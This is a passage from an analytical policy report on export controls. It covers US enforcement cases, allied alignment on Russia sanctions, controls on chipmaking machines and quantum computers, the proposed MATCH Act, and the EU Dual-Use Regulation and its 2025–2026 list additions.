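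Bosch's German factories used equipment that brought their products under the foreign direct product rule. BIS said the company's small US export compliance team "did not have sufficient expertise or resources" to deal with the rule when it appeared in 2020. Bosch reported the violations itself, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing the disclosure and the company's cooperation. That decision gives other companies a reason to report their own violations.

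Even the maximum fine deters only if the risk of getting caught is high enough. Suppose a company makes a 40 per cent profit on illegal sales and faces a fine of twice their value. If the fine were the only penalty, the sales would be profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught was below 20 per cent. Large companies also risk losing their reputation and their right to trade in American goods. A small firm set up to buy servers may have few assets and no reputation to protect, so a fine does little to deter it.

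### Enforcement or guidance

In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) writes for CSIS that Commerce is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes steps to keep the compliance burden manageable. In the three settlement cases, published guidance with clear examples might have kept Applied Materials from using the wrong test and helped Bosch's small team understand a new rule. It would have done less for Cadence, whose lawyers had already recognised the problem.

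Guidance also costs less than a years-long investigation, and it reaches companies that BIS will never inspect. But it works only on companies that want to comply. The government needs inspectors, supplier records and help from other countries to counter deliberate diversion. A fine may persuade other companies to take their duties seriously if they can tell what those duties are.

The bureau's budget plans heavily favour enforcement. The new engineers it wants for fiscal 2027 would join the enforcement team, while exporters complain that too few licensing officers understand semiconductors. Assigning some of those engineers to answer companies' technical questions might prevent mistakes like those at Bosch and give investigators more time for cases like Megaspeed.

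## Matching national controls without a treaty: Russia, chipmaking machines and quantum computers

US export controls on a product achieve little if buyers can get it from another country. Since Russia began blocking new entries on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, the United States and its partners have aligned their controls outside the multilateral regimes in three main areas: goods for Russia, chipmaking machines and quantum computers. In each area, Washington gave other governments a different incentive to write the control into their own law, and the costs to the partners also differed.

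### Russia: an exemption for countries that adopt the same controls

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS announced that it would refuse most licences for listed technology going to Russia. It also issued a foreign direct product rule that applied the same restrictions to listed goods made abroad with American technology. Many European and Asian exports to Russia would have needed American licences, but BIS exempted exports from countries that adopted substantially similar controls. It initially exempted 32 countries: the EU's 27 members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

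South Korea was not on the initial list of exempt countries, so its electronics companies would have to get US permission to sell to Russia, while their Japanese rivals dealt only with their own government. Within about a week, South Korea promised matching controls and the United States agreed to exempt it. The group of countries with matching controls eventually grew to 39 members, counting the United States and Taiwan.

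Most members lost few chip sales by joining, since Russia bought less than 0.1 per cent of the world's chips before the war, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. The invasion had also settled whether Russia was a threat, a question CoCom's members had often argued over.

The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States drew up a list of "common high priority" items, based largely on parts that Ukraine had recovered from Russian missiles and drones. By February 2024 it had 50 entries in several tiers, with integrated circuits at the top. The list identifies goods by international customs codes, whereas an ordinary control list uses technical parameters. A customs officer in Kazakhstan or a bank in Dubai can look up the code on an invoice without knowing how fast a chip runs. But one code can cover processors for both missiles and washing machines, so honest traders face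 more checks.

The Kyiv School of Economics estimated from trade records that Russia imported $8.77 billion worth of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. Imports had fallen sharply in the months after the invasion, but Russian buyers found new suppliers.

Russia's spending overstates how much it received, because it paid more for each item. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for controlled goods rose by about 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for other customers. If a country spends 10 per cent less on parts and their price has risen by half, it gets 40 per cent fewer of them. The controls therefore worked partly as a tax on Russia's arms industry, but a government at war can afford the higher prices because each missile needs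 only a few chips.

**Rerouting.** Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped after the invasion, particularly in sanctioned goods. This increase was small compared with the fall in direct exports to Russia. China was a much larger source of goods for Russia. In 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said China supplied about 90 per cent of Russia's imported microelectronics and 70 per cent of its imported machine tools. Many of the chips that passed through China and Hong Kong carried Western brands, so their makers were based in coalition countries, but the traders who resold them were not.

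In December 2023 the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military suppliers. Chinese banks became much more cautious, and some Chinese exports to Russia fell in the following months. Such threats are more effective against a large bank, which cannot risk losing its access to dollars, than against a small trading company, which can close and reopen under another name.

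### The 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of machines for making advanced chips. American companies, including Applied Materials and Lam Research, lost sales at once, while ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still sell many of the machines that Chinese factories needed. The three governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but never published it, so outsiders can judge it only by the rules that followed.

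Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list from 23 July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. Exporters could use simpler licences for 42 friendly destinations but needed individual licences for others, including China. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered some deposition machines and ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print circuits by shining deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. Neither government named China as its target.

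The Dutch and American rules differed on two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The main technical test was overlay, which is how precisely a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the next. The Dutch controlled machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better. The United States set its limit at 2.4 nanometres in October 2023. It also claimed authority over Dutch machines with any American content if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory. ASML therefore needed an American licence to export some machines that the Dutch government did not control. The Dutch government took over the licensing of these models in September 2024.

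The delay gave Chinese companies time to stock up. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. Some of these machines had been on order for a long time, and ASML had Dutch licences to continue certain deliveries until the end of the year. By the time the controls were fully in force, Chinese factories had received many of the machines the controls were meant to block.

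In December 2024 the United States formally rewarded governments whose controls matched its own. A new foreign direct product rule covered chipmaking machines made abroad but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. Exports from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel and Malaysia were not exempt.

### Why a small group finds it easier to agree and harder to pay

Suppose a buyer spends $30 billion a year on machines from 30 countries, each with an equal share. A ban costs each country $1 billion a year in sales, but there are 435 pairs of governments that may have differences to settle. If only three countries make the machines, there are three pairs, and officials know every important company by name, but each country gives up $10 billion a year.

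If one of 30 equal suppliers stays out of a ban, the buyer keeps only about 3 per cent of its supply, but if one of three stays out, it keeps a third. Each of the three therefore has more influence over the terms and comes under more pressure to join. The Dutch felt that pressure over ASML. Holland High Tech (2025), a Dutch industry organisation, describes the later move to EU-wide controls as a way to spare individual member states from facing such pressure alone.

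Chipmaking machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands are only partly interchangeable. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so a Dutch export ban on them works without other countries' help. American and Japanese companies compete in etching and deposition machines, so a ban by one government mostly moves orders to the other country's companies. The United States therefore needed Japan's cooperation mainly to keep American companies from losing orders to Japanese competitors, and the Netherlands' cooperation to deny China machines that American companies did not make.

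ASML's sales to China came to about €10 billion in 2024, or 36 per cent of its total. It could lose those sales if the controls became much broader, which helps to explain why the Dutch government has preferred narrow technical limits.

### Servicing, parts and older machines

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates. Since 2022, the United States has largely barred its companies and engineers from servicing advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories, including models they can no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. A ban on servicing would affect the machines that Chinese companies bought while the three governments were negotiating. It would also break contracts with customers who bought their machines legally.

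Components are another gap in the controls. A Chinese toolmaker that cannot import a complete etching machine may be able to buy the pumps, valves and power supplies to build one. Miller & Chevalier note that the US AI Action Plan called for closing loopholes in the controls on such sub-systems. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, partly with components from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, but it shows why a ban on complete new machines may not be enough.

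Older lithography machines can also print finer patterns than their specifications suggest if a factory exposes the same layer several times, though this lowers output and causes more defects. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC probably used this method for the 7-nanometre processor that Huawei put in a phone in 2023. Many American restrictions depend on whether a factory makes advanced chips, so a buyer can order machines for a factory that makes older chips and later move them to an advanced one.

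These gaps show up in the sales figures. In October 2025 the US House of Representatives' select committee on China reported that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Much of this equipment was for making ordinary chips and was sold legally. Even so, the increase makes it hard to argue that the toolmakers had lost their Chinese business as a whole because of the controls.

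Allied companies with factories in China had a separate dispute with Washington. Some had been receiving American machines as validated end users. At the end of 2025, BIS removed three facilities from that programme, including ones run by the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. It then reportedly gave the companies permission for one year at a time. Korean companies that follow the rules must now plan factories that will run for decades without knowing whether their permits will be renewed each year.

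### A deadline for allies: the MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allied suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill. If they did not, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology. After the United States introduced controls in October 2022, Japan took about 290 days to put its own into effect and the Netherlands about 330.

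The bill would restrict servicing of existing machines in the factories it covers, which include any advanced Chinese facility and those of the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. It would also write the controls into statute, so a president alone could not trade them away.

Its sponsors argue that the current arrangement punishes American companies. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said that US controls were stricter than those of close allies and that Beijing used front companies to get around a "patchwork of entity-based restrictions" (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). The complaint about unequal rules is well founded for servicing but weaker for lithography, where no American company has had losses equivalent to ASML's.

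The Netherlands and Japan declined to comment publicly on the bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, which calls the extension of US jurisdiction a possible sticking point. Virtually every advanced chipmaking tool depends on some American software or know-how, so the rule would cover sales between foreign companies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the main targets.

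The threat is credible in the short term because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego and could not quickly replace them. But a government that expects Washington to keep making such threats has a reason to fund suppliers elsewhere, and officials coerced into a control may enforce it without enthusiasm. The National Academies panel had the same worry about CoCom in 1987.

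The bill had 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) reported that it was still before Congress on 22 July. Like the Chip Security Act, it will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

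In October 2026 Britain announced plans for further controls of its own on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing. It expected them to take effect in early December, subject to approval by ministers and Parliament (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026)).

### The slow search for "emerging and foundational" technologies

The quantum controls began with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, an American law that predates both the war and the chip restrictions. The act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet controlled. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether a control would harm American research and whether it would slow the technology's spread. They must also invite public comment and propose the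 technology to the relevant multilateral regime. If the regime has not listed it after three years, the government can decide whether to keep the control.

In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It did not ask about foundational technologies until August 2020. One early control, in January 2020, covered a narrow type of software that uses AI to analyse satellite images. In 2021 a commission that advises Congress on China criticised the Commerce Department for failing to carry out the law.

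The delay was understandable. A control on "AI" would cover much of the software industry, so officials had to find particular items with measurable limits, and companies warned that unilateral controls would push research abroad. BIS mostly waited for the regimes to agree on new items. In 2022 it stopped trying to distinguish emerging from foundational technologies because arguments over the label were adding to the delay.

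### An exception for countries with equivalent controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), published on 6 September, added 18 entries to the American control list and changed nine others. The entries cover quantum computers and their parts, some chipmaking equipment, know-how for gate-all-around transistors, and machines that print metal parts. Exporters need a licence for every destination, even Canada, Britain and Australia. Those three countries are exempt from many other US controls, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024).

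A new licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, removes this requirement for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. BIS publishes a table of which countries qualify for which items. In September 2024, for example, the table listed Germany but not France for the refrigerators used in quantum computers, because Germany already controlled them. A company in Colorado could therefore ship a refrigerator to Germany without a licence. Shipments to France would need a licence from 5 November, when a grace period for quantum goods ended, unless BIS had added France to the table by then. BIS would normally grant the licence, because it presumes approval for most Wassenaar members. It presumes denial for countries such as China and Russia, and judges other destinations case by case.

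The table that Morgan Lewis reproduce has 24 rows, and the number for which each country qualified on the first day varied widely:

| Country | Rows with full or partial eligibility, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Italy | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 24 |
| Germany | 15 |
| Australia | 13 |
| Canada | 12 |
| France | 12 |
| Spain | 9 |
| Japan | 4 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add a country to its table as soon as that country's controls are in place, without waiting for a plenary, and no member can veto another's admission. BIS recognised Denmark and Finland on 17 September 2024 and gave Japan more entries the same day. Norway followed on 1 November and the Netherlands on 2 December, according to a later version of the table.

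A government can qualify for the exception by adopting the same technical limits as the United States, even if it makes different licensing decisions. Italy qualified for every row, but its officials can still approve a customer that American officials would refuse. The United States keeps some control over its own products. For example, a quantum computer shipped from Colorado to Milan without a licence still needs American permission before it can be sent on to Beijing. That control generally does not extend to a computer designed and built in Italy.

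CSIS adds that the exception works only if governments know which companies matter. If an important supplier is in a country that has not joined, the United States may fall back on rules that apply to foreign-made goods.

**Foreign researchers.** A strict deemed-export rule could have harmed American quantum companies more than China. Temporary residents earn more than half of American degrees in the field, and BIS wrote that requiring licences for staff from countries such as China would be "devastating" to progress. It therefore issued a general licence that lets such staff work with controlled quantum technology. Employers must report on this access every year and tell BIS within 30 days when one of these employees leaves. BIS can withdraw an individual's access, but by then the person may have learned most of what the control was meant to protect.

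### How Britain, Canada and Japan matched the controls

France announced quantum controls in February 2024, and Britain's took effect on 1 April, five months before the American rule. During those months, British companies needed a licence to export quantum computers that American competitors could export more freely. The British government held no formal consultation, arguing that the threat was serious and that no other policy would achieve the same result (Department for Business and Trade, *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). It expected the controls to noticeably affect only a few quantum companies.

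The Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2024) describes in more detail how a government prepares such a control. Canadian officials consulted industry several times between 2019 and 2023 and contacted every known maker of quantum computers again in January 2024. The companies mainly asked Canada to act together with similar countries, so that foreign competitors would face the same rules. Canada used one company's technical comments in developing its position at the Wassenaar Arrangement. Officials based the limits on work already done there, so they did not have to negotiate a new text.

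Canada expected the controls to affect six companies and lead to about six permit applications a year. It usually decides complete applications for low-risk countries within ten business days and harder ones within 40. Exports to the United States need no permit. The burden was small partly because Canada had few quantum computers to export and its chip companies did not expect to export the listed equipment soon.

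Canada's first order covered five types of item. Nine months later, the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2025) replaced the entry with a longer one. The newly defined terms include "laser", "composite" and "matrix", which the British rules use for metal 3D printers and heat-resistant coatings. Canada therefore seems to have moved closer to the full British and American lists.

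Japan's expanded controls on quantum computers, chip technology and electron microscopes took effect in September 2024. The government presented them as a supplement to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Japan's trade ministry had proposed working with countries outside the Arrangement, including Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines. Those countries make few quantum computers, but goods could be shipped through them.

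### Two entries for a quantum computer

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can exist in combinations of 0 and 1. Today's qubits have frequent errors, so the number of qubits alone is a poor measure of what a machine can do. The American entry, 4A906, and the British one, PL9014, therefore combine the number of working physical qubits with the average error rate of the controlled-NOT gate, a basic operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of another.

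The British text, in the UK Government's *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), has the same eight bands as the American one:

| Working physical qubits | Computer is listed if its error rate is at or below |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

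The maximum error rate at which a computer is listed rises with the number of qubits because a larger machine can use some of its qubits to correct mistakes in others. The bands create some odd boundaries, since a computer with 99 qubits and an error rate of 0.05 per cent is not listed, but one with 100 qubits and the same error rate is.

New Scientist reported in July 2024 that several countries had adopted the same limits and that governments would not explain the science behind them. BIS gave a partial explanation two months later, saying that 34 qubits at the specified error rates represented a high level of sophistication. Physicists outside government could not test that judgement before the first countries acted on it, much as security researchers had not seen the Wassenaar text on intrusion software in advance.

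The rest of the two entries is also nearly identical:

| Part of the control | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and circuits that hold qubits | Listed if specially designed for a listed computer | Same |
| Parts that control or measure qubits | Listed if specially designed for a listed computer | Same |
| Quantum annealers, which mainly solve optimisation problems | Not listed | Not listed |
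| Software for developing or producing the listed chips, circuits and parts | Listed | Same |
| Know-how for developing or producing those items or that software | Listed | Same |
| Know-how for using that software | Listed | Not listed |
| Destinations | All, with an exception for matching countries | All |

The last difference in coverage, on know-how for using software, should rarely matter. A difference over the term "specially designed" could matter more, though it is less visible because the two countries' entries read alike. American export law defines the term, with rules that release some parts from control, for instance those also in production for an uncontrolled product. British law uses the term without that definition. An electronics company that sells one controller for both listed and unlisted machines could therefore need a licence in Britain but not in the United States.

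The British regulations also listed AI chips, but this entry matched American controls much less closely. A chip needed a licence if it had a total processing performance of at least 6,000 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The United States had dropped this kind of double test in 2023. Nvidia had designed its H800 chip to get around the American test, and the H800 would not have needed a licence under the British entry either. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports that Britain replaced these national entries in December 2025 with new ones modelled on an EU list, and warns that the EU, British and American lists still differ in scope.

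### Biotechnology equipment: a control without partners

In January 2025 BIS added two types of laboratory instrument to its export control list without a group of countries that had matching controls. One is the high-parameter flow cytometer, which passes cells through a laser beam and measures many features of each. The other is a type of mass spectrometer that identifies proteins and other molecules in a sample. BIS was concerned that the instruments could produce the large, high-quality biological datasets needed to train AI models for designing biological systems.

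Thousands of hospitals and laboratories use similar instruments for ordinary medicine, and Japanese and European companies also make them. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy an American model can therefore try to buy a Japanese or European one, unless American rules also cover that product. The control may delay some purchases or deny buyers a particular feature, but it will probably cost American companies sales without denying China much data.

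The United States can still try to persuade others. Its quantum controls followed years of technical discussion in Vienna, and many governments had agreed on the text before BIS acted. The EU's first step in this field, in November 2025, covered a different instrument, the peptide synthesiser, which assembles short chains of amino acids.

### Comparing the three arrangements

| | Russia | Chipmaking machines | Quantum computers |
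|---|---|---|---|
| Main participants | 39 governments | 3 governments | The United States and at least 12 partners |
| Time to match | Days to weeks after the first US rule | 9 to 11 months after the first US rule | About 7 months from France's controls to Japan's |
| Incentive to join | Exporters avoid American licensing | Diplomatic pressure; a formal exemption from December 2024 | Buyers can import listed American items without a licence |
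| Cost to partners | Low for most | High | Low so far |
| Main gap | Chips resold through China and other countries | Servicing, parts and older machines | China's own quantum industry |

How quickly governments agreed depended more on how much trade they stood to lose and whether they saw the same threat than on how many of them were involved. Thirty-nine governments could act against Russia within weeks because they were responding to a war and most had little technology trade to lose. Agreement on chipmaking machines took almost a year, even with only three governments involved, because two of them were giving up large sales for a policy that Washington had chosen first.

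The quantum controls have not yet faced that kind of test. Few companies sell machines above the limits, so governments could agree before anyone had much business to protect. The controls have also achieved little so far, because China has its own quantum laboratories and does not need Western machines to build its own. If quantum computers become a major export, governments may disagree about which customers to refuse.

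Unlike CoCom, none of the three arrangements requires governments to review one another's sales. If the Netherlands lets ASML service a Chinese factory, the United States can complain, threaten or apply its own rules to the American parts, but it has no vote on the decision. Partners do exchange intelligence and discuss particular companies, especially on Russia. How much they share depends on relations between the governments, and the MATCH Act would put a 150-day deadline on the same allies that the United States asks for information about diverted goods.

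## The European Union: one control list and 27 licensing authorities

The 27 members of the European Union share one legally binding control list. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation, requires a licence to export any item on the list from any member state to a destination outside the EU. National governments decide on the licence applications. The European Commission, the EU's executive, updates the list, and since September 2025 it has added items that Russia blocked the Wassenaar Arrangement from adopting.

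### Who issues the licences

The common list, Annex I of the regulation, has more than 1,800 items and draws on the four multilateral regimes and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A company applies to the authority of the country where it is established, even if the goods will leave from a port elsewhere in the EU, and the licence is valid throughout the EU. National law or practice sets how long officials have to decide, so the EU has no common equivalent of the American 90 days.

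The latest licensing figures, for 2024, come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The figures for general licences are counts of reported uses.

| Type of licence | Who can use it | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One exporter, for one foreign buyer | 18,549 | €24 billion |
| Global | One exporter, for several buyers or countries | At most about 2,100 | €36.5 billion |
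| EU general | Any exporter that meets the published conditions | 89,388 | €9 billion |
| National general | Exporters in the state that created it, on the same basis | 23,406 | €1 billion |

EU001 accounts for nearly all use of EU general licences. It covers exports to ten friendly countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Governments authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion in total, up from €71 billion in 2023.

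EU governments refused 487 transactions, worth €0.2 billion. According to the Commission, this is 0.01 per cent of EU goods exports, but most goods never need a licence. When compared with individual licences alone, refusals amounted to about one case in 40, or less than 1 per cent by value. China was the largest destination for individual licences, with €9.6 billion, or 36 per cent of the total. Recorded violations rose from 192 to 270 in a year, which could mean more violations or better detection.

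### When governments disagree about a sale

If Germany refuses to let a company sell a machine tool to a factory in Turkey, it must notify the Commission and the other member states. If an Italian company later applies to sell an equivalent tool to the same factory, Italy must consult Germany before deciding. Germany then has ten working days to say whether it considers the two sales essentially identical, and if it doesn't reply, it is presumed not to. Italy may still approve the sale, but it must then explain its decision to all the other member states.

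This is stricter than Wassenaar's procedure, under which Italy would report the sale only after approving it. The weak point is the definition of an essentially identical sale, which must involve the same user or recipient, so a factory might avoid the check by ordering through a newly created company.

A member state has a veto, as every CoCom member did, only when the goods are on its territory. If the German company's tool is in a Belgian warehouse, Germany must consult Belgium before granting an individual licence for most destinations, and Belgium can block the licence by objecting within ten working days. A government whose only ground is its own security can ask another to refuse or revoke a licence, but the talks that follow are not binding.

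The Dual-Use Coordination Group discusses how to apply the regulation. The Commission chairs it, and each member state sends a representative. The group met eight times in 2024 and covered subjects such as who counts as an exporter and how to control technology sent electronically. It has no power over individual licences.

### Unlisted items

The regulation's main catch-all control, Article 4, covers unlisted items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. It normally applies only if the authorities have warned the exporter of such a use or the exporter knows of it.

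Governments may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The European Commission's information note on *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) shows that 15 states and two of Belgium's three regions have done so. Germany, France, the Netherlands and eight others have not. A Swedish company with suspicions about a customer therefore needs a licence that a German competitor would not.

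It is also unclear how far the military part of Article 4 covers China. EU leaders announced an arms embargo on China in 1989, but they did so in a political declaration, and the regulation counts only embargoes imposed through certain formal decisions. In January 2025 Poland, which was chairing the member governments' meetings, wanted to clarify what "embargo" means. It thought governments increasingly differed in how they used the catch-all, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2025).

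Article 5 is a similar catch-all for surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression or serious human rights violations. Only nine states and part of Belgium have extended it to cases where the exporter suspects such use. In 2024, governments received 320 licence applications for listed and unlisted surveillance items, granted 293 licences and refused 13.

### From a Finnish list to a Polish licence

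Under Article 9, a member state can on its own control items that are not on the EU list, for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 10 lets other member states use that state's list. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the national lists the Commission published in July 2026. Finland's list covers high-performance chips such as graphics processors, the type most AI companies use.

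Suppose that in August 2026 a Polish company wants to sell servers containing such chips to a data centre in Kazakhstan, and that Finland has listed the chips but neither Poland nor the EU has. The control would pass from Finland to Poland as follows:

1. Finland notifies the Commission and the other governments of its list and its reasons.
2. The Commission publishes the list in the EU's Official Journal.
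3. Polish officials learn that the data centre may serve a group planning attacks on power grids, and inform the company.
4. The company now needs a Polish licence for the sale, and Poland alerts its customs service.
5. If Poland refuses the licence, it tells the Commission and the other governments.

Without the third step, the Polish company can export the servers freely, although a Finnish company would need a licence for the same sale. The law firm Sidley, in *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021), calls national controls "transmissible", but officials have to extend them to exporters one at a time.

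Some governments have described the mechanism as stronger than it is. An earlier *Outcome of Proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* from the Council of the European Union (2025) records that in December 2024 several wanted to tell the United States that national lists "can be directly applicable" in other member states. They had a reason to say so, because the United States was deciding country by country who qualified for its exception for equivalent controls. The Commission had published the first compilation of national lists in October 2023, according to ESU (2023), a research unit at the University of Liège, but by January 2025 the Commission could point to only one state that had used Article 10.

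A Finnish company could also sell the chips to a Polish one, which could then export them. Goods generally move freely inside the EU. Finland may require a licence for the first sale if its officials or the seller know that the chips will leave the EU without further processing, but the regulation does not oblige it to.

### Adding items that Wassenaar did not adopt

By 2025 seven member states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, had national controls on emerging technologies, and these controls could differ in wording and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) had warned of a fragmented single market and of foreign pressure on individual states. It proposed adding to the EU's common list items whose adoption had been blocked in the multilateral export control regimes.

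EU governments were interested in making temporary additions to the control list but unsure whether the law allowed it. In May 2024 they asked for more analysis of how existing rules could permit such additions, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). By December all of them agreed that new controls were urgent. The Commission said it still had to assess whether the proposals were feasible, and reminded them of the European Parliament's role as co-legislator.

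On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had two months to object, and neither did. The list took effect on 15 November 2025.

Article 17 lets the European Commission amend Annex I "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. The Commission argues in the memorandum attached to its *Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) that this includes commitments that states have made as Wassenaar members, even if Wassenaar has not yet added them to its own list. On this reading, if Russia vetoes a Wassenaar entry, the states that wanted it can still commit themselves to it.

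The counterargument is that a state acts as a Wassenaar member when it joins a consensus there, not when it agrees on something with its EU neighbours. Cyprus does not even belong to Wassenaar. If 27 governments can create a "commitment" by notifying the Commission, Article 17 hardly limits what the Commission may add with their consent. The EU treaties let the Commission amend only the non-essential parts of a law in this way, and going beyond the regimes' lists is arguably a decision for Parliament and the Council.

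These objections follow from the text of the law, and no government or EU institution appears to have brought them to court. The open resistance has been more political. In January 2025 some governments had reservations about further convergence of export control policy, which they regarded as foreign and security policy and so a national prerogative. The Commission's reading is easiest to defend for items that Wassenaar's members had already negotiated in Vienna, because the governments took part in those talks, and would be harder to defend for an item that nobody had proposed there. An exporter that needs a licence only because of the new entries could still challenge them in a national court, which could refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

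The legislators also had little chance to review the practice. The Commission received the power to amend the list for five years from 9 September 2021. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. The Commission had to report on its use of the power by December 2025, but its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* on this delegation of power (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, about six weeks after the deadline for objections. The report calls for a tacit extension.

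In the EU's numbering, the first of an entry's last three digits shows where the control came from. Numbers below 100 come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, and the 100s come from the missile regime. The Commission numbered the new items in the 500s so exporters can see that no regime has adopted them. Entry 4A506 covers quantum computers, and others cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, metal 3D printers and heat-resistant coatings. On 24 November 2025, the Netherlands changed its own rules to account for their overlap with the new EU entries, retroactive to 15 November.

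### The update of November 2026

The Commission expanded the series with Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a company that sells export control software, lists the additions:

| Entry | Additions |
|---|---|
| 3B501, chipmaking equipment | Machines that deposit the metals molybdenum and ruthenium; equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography and its masks; machines that clean wafers one at a time |
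| 3A501, electronic components | More types of integrated circuit; power switches; certain sensors that measure rotation |

Chipmakers are turning to molybdenum and ruthenium for the finest wiring in advanced chips because copper and tungsten conduct less well at that size. The masks carry the pattern that a lithography machine prints, so a factory needs new ones for every chip design. With these additions, the EU list covers more of the steps around lithography, where Chinese factories can also run short of equipment.

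The practical effect on AI chips is less certain. The Commission's summary gives no performance thresholds, so an exporter has to compare each chip with the control-list entry itself. European companies make few AI chips, so the new control will mainly affect distributors and data-centre companies that send imported chips on to other countries. Many of those exports already need American permission.

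At least one item seems to have moved from a national list to the common one. Spain's list in July 2026 included 3D printing equipment for energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants, and the November update added equipment of this kind to Annex I. National lists still exist, and in January 2026 the government of Flanders, one of Belgium's regions, was preparing its own control under Article 9, according to documents listed in the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026).

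### How much power for Brussels?

Supporters of a stronger central role want to protect individual states from foreign pressure like that the Netherlands faced over ASML. A common entry on the EU control list helps, because the Dutch government no longer has to justify the control as its own decision. But the Dutch government still decides on each licence, so the United States can still press it to refuse a particular sale. Only a central licensing office would remove that pressure. The published minutes of the December and January meetings record no government asking for one.

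A common list also gives companies the same rules across the single market, which Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supports. Another trade association, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), prefers controls negotiated in wider forums such as Wassenaar. Fragmented export controls may also have hurt the EU diplomatically. When the AI Diffusion Rule put EU members in different tiers, the Commission partly blamed this fragmentation. The Commission was partly guessing, because it had asked Washington how the top-tier countries were chosen and had received no answer.

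Supporters of national control argue that licensing decisions often depend on secret intelligence and on relations with particular countries, matters for which national governments answer to their own voters. New controls also cost some countries more than others. An entry on lithography affects the Netherlands far more than Portugal, yet both take part in deciding on it. The 2025 procedure protected the Dutch in one respect, since the Commission acted only after all the governments had accepted the additions. It got around Russia's veto but in practice left each of the 27 governments able to hold up the next addition.

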